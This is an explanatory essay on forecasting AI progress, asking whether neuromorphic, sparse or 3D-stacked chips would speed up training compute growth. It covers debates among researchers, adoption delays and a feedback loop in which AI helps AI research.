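If a forecaster assumed that effective compute grows 15-fold a year and then added a sevenfold gain for sparse models, the forecast would count that gain twice and be about nine months too early. Only future increases in sparsity would be new gains, and even those may just continue the existing trend.

Hardware gains can also be counted twice. The growth in training compute already includes chips getting 1.41 times faster every year. Neuromorphic chips that merely matched this rate would not change the forecast, so only gains beyond it should count.

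Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* splits the gains differently. The researchers trained small models using the public training methods and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better model designs and training methods cut it by a factor of 3.7. Hardware could still contribute to better data, even though it can't improve the text on the internet. Developers increasingly train on text that other models generate, and chips that generate tokens cheaply would lower the cost of that data.

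The researchers warn against concluding that model design hardly matters. They think mixture-of-experts models and sparse attention mainly helped by making larger amounts of compute usable, a benefit that doesn't show up in a test with at most 10<sup>19</sup> operations. If they are right, sparsity has done more for progress than its compute savings suggest, but developers got that benefit on GPUs.

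How much the field speeds up also depends on who can use the hardware. MIT FutureTech's *3 Questions* (2026) describes a study of 809 language models that separates compute and shared algorithmic progress from the advantages of individual companies. If only one company could use a much better chip, it would pull ahead of its rivals, but the field as a whole would speed up less than if everyone could buy the chip.

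### Does available hardware decide which ideas succeed?

Besides making today's models cheaper to run, different hardware could have a larger effect by leading researchers to different models. The computer scientist Sara Hooker coined the term "hardware lottery" for the way some research ideas succeed because they suit the available chips, whether or not they are better. Neural networks, for example, became dominant only after researchers started training them on GPUs.

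Kudithipudi, Schuman and colleagues (2025), including Aimone, apply this argument to brain-like chips in their *Nature* review, *Neuromorphic computing at scale*. They hope for an "AlexNet moment". AlexNet, the image-recognition network that made deep learning famous in 2012, was trained on just two GPUs. They argue that a neuromorphic breakthrough might likewise start on a small system and then attract the money for large ones.

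They also suggest that sparsity could make the scaling curve steeper, so that models improve more with each increase in size. This would be a lasting change rather than a jump. Researchers often describe the part of a model's loss that training can remove as

$$L = a\,C^{-b}$$

where C is training compute, a is a constant and b is the slope. With the slope of 0.093 that Gundlach and colleagues measured for transformers, halving L takes about 1,700 times as much compute, or 4.6 years of fivefold growth. If the slope were 10% steeper, it would take about 880 times as much, or 4.2 years, and every later halving would come sooner too. But Kudithipudi and colleagues present the steeper slope as a possibility and don't report a measurement of it.

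Physics World's *Are neuromorphic systems the future of high-performance computing?* describes a debate in which Kwabena Boahen, who runs the Brains in Silicon lab at Stanford, argued that the success of neuromorphic computing depends on packing in ever more components, as chipmakers did under Moore's law. He said that building upwards in three dimensions would help.

Packing units into a cube instead of a flat square shortens the distances between them but makes heat harder to remove. A million units form a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 in a flat square, or 100 by 100 by 100 in a cube. The sides of the cube are a tenth as long, so signals travel much less far and use less energy. But the cube has only 60,000 unit-sized patches on its surface, so each must carry away the heat of about 17 units, while the flat chip has a patch for every unit. The cube therefore works only if its units use far less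 energy on average, which sparse activity could achieve by keeping them silent most of the time.

Three-dimensional chips could in principle keep improving for many years. If designers doubled the number of layers every two years, computing power per chip would grow by an extra factor of 1.41 a year. On top of existing trends, this would raise the growth of training compute from fivefold to about sevenfold a year. Boahen acknowledged many challenges. GPU makers could also stack layers, as memory makers already do.

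### Missing chips or missing algorithms

Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, objected in the same debate that spikes are an inefficient way to represent numbers. He thinks neuromorphic systems are useful for simulating biology but poorly suited to much of what computers do now. Nvidia sells competing hardware, but his claim about spikes is easy to check. A chip that counts spikes may need 255 of them to send the number 255, while an ordinary chip needs eight binary digits.

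Ralph Etienne-Cummings of Johns Hopkins University, who argued for neuromorphic computing, replied in effect that this misses how spikes work, because the information lies in the intervals between them. A spike that can arrive at any of 256 moments does carry as much information as eight bits. However, the receiver may have to wait 256 steps for it, so the chip saves energy by taking longer.

Yann LeCun, then at Meta, agreed with Dally that engineers should be selective about what they copy from the brain. He said analogue electronics were very hard to build and integrate, and thought neuromorphic chips could serve as accelerators for particular tasks, such as running augmented-reality glasses. But Physics World reports that the share of the audience who saw neuromorphic systems as the future of high-performance computing rose from 46% to 56% during the debate, though a poll of people who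 chose to attend is weak evidence about the technology.

These disagreements depend on whether the field lacks chips or algorithms. If Hooker's argument applies, researchers may have overlooked good brain-like algorithms because they run badly on GPUs. But if such algorithms don't exist yet, a better chip wouldn't be useful until someone developed them.

The answer depends partly on whether a good algorithm shows its value in small tests. Gundlach and colleagues found two innovations whose benefits depend on scale. One, the transformer, beat the LSTM even in tiny experiments, so researchers could have recognised its value without a large computer. The other, a better balance of model size and data, made little difference except in larger runs. They also raise the possibility of algorithms that do worse than the alternatives at small scale but better at large scale, which ordinary experiments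 would not find.

So a brain-like algorithm could be going unnoticed in this way, but the small experiments with local learning rules give little reason to expect one. Kudithipudi and colleagues also concede that engineers could reach the same efficiencies without copying the brain, though they believe that drawing on evolution's solutions would be quicker. Mixture-of-experts models and NorthPole suggest that the engineering approach has been quick enough.

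### How long adoption would take

Even a clearly better chip would need software. Developers who use GPUs can write a model in PyTorch and let mature tools handle the details. Kudithipudi and colleagues list what neuromorphic programmers lack, including tools for optimising finished models and running them across a data centre, and compilers that move a model from one kind of chip to another. Programmers often have to work close to the hardware, and a model written for one neuromorphic chip may not run on the next.

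It is also harder to convince investors to fund neuromorphic computing. Quantum computing has attracted billions of dollars, partly because researchers proved that a quantum computer would have an advantage in factoring large numbers. Kudithipudi and colleagues point out that neuromorphic computing has no comparable proof. They cite a forecast that the market for neuromorphic chips would reach $556.6 million by 2026. At its rate in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic alone spends that much on computing in about five days.

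Meanwhile GPUs keep getting better. Suppose a design is ten times as good as today's GPU but takes several years to reach the market without improving further. If GPUs gain a factor of 1.41 a year, its lead shrinks as follows:

| Years until launch | Remaining lead | Value in compute growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 17 months |
| 2 | 5.0 | 12 months |
| 4 | 2.5 | 7 months |
| 6 | 1.3 | 2 months |

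The lead may shrink even faster for chips whose main strength is memory. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. The first measure accounts for memory and communication between chips, so mainstream accelerator makers seem to be improving what neuromorphic designers criticise.

Past projects suggest that delays of several years are normal. Intel took four years to go from Loihi to Loihi 2 and another two and a half to unveil Hala Point. Six years after Nvidia began selling hardware for 2:4 sparsity, the published experiments in training with it are still small. If AI systems automate AI research around 2028, a neuromorphic chip still being designed in late 2026 would probably arrive too late to contribute. Cerebras machines are more likely to contribute, because OpenAI is already adding them in stages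 through 2028.

Faster AI progress could also speed the adoption of neuromorphic hardware. AI systems that can do research could write the missing compilers, convert existing models and test thousands of unusual algorithms. The hardware might then spread quickly even though it had done little to cause that progress.

Hardware gains would also matter more if AI research were producing models that sped up further research. Cunningham and colleagues model a loop in which better AI models help researchers find better algorithms, which produce better models. They calculate that the loop would keep accelerating on its own if a one-point rise on Epoch AI's capabilities index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the actual effect has been 9% since coding agents launched, and they think it has been increasing.

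At 9%, the loop has 60% of the strength it needs to sustain itself. Suppose, for simplicity, that each unit of extra progress leads to another 0.6 units. A one-time hardware gain worth one unit then brings a total of 1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + … = 2.5 units as its effect fades. If the loop passed the threshold, the same gain would keep growing, so a one-time jump would become a lasting acceleration. This assumes that nothing else holds research back, but Cunningham and colleagues list compute for experiments among the likely bottlenecks. A chip that made experiments cheaper would ease that bottleneck.

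Forecasters can include such a chip in existing kinds of models. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), for example, treats better hardware and better algorithms as gains that all developers share. In such a model, a one-time improvement in chips would be a single jump in hardware efficiency, and Boahen's growing stacks would raise the yearly rate at which efficiency improves. Choosing the numbers is harder, because nobody has yet measured how much a neuromorphic chip would speed up the training of a large model.
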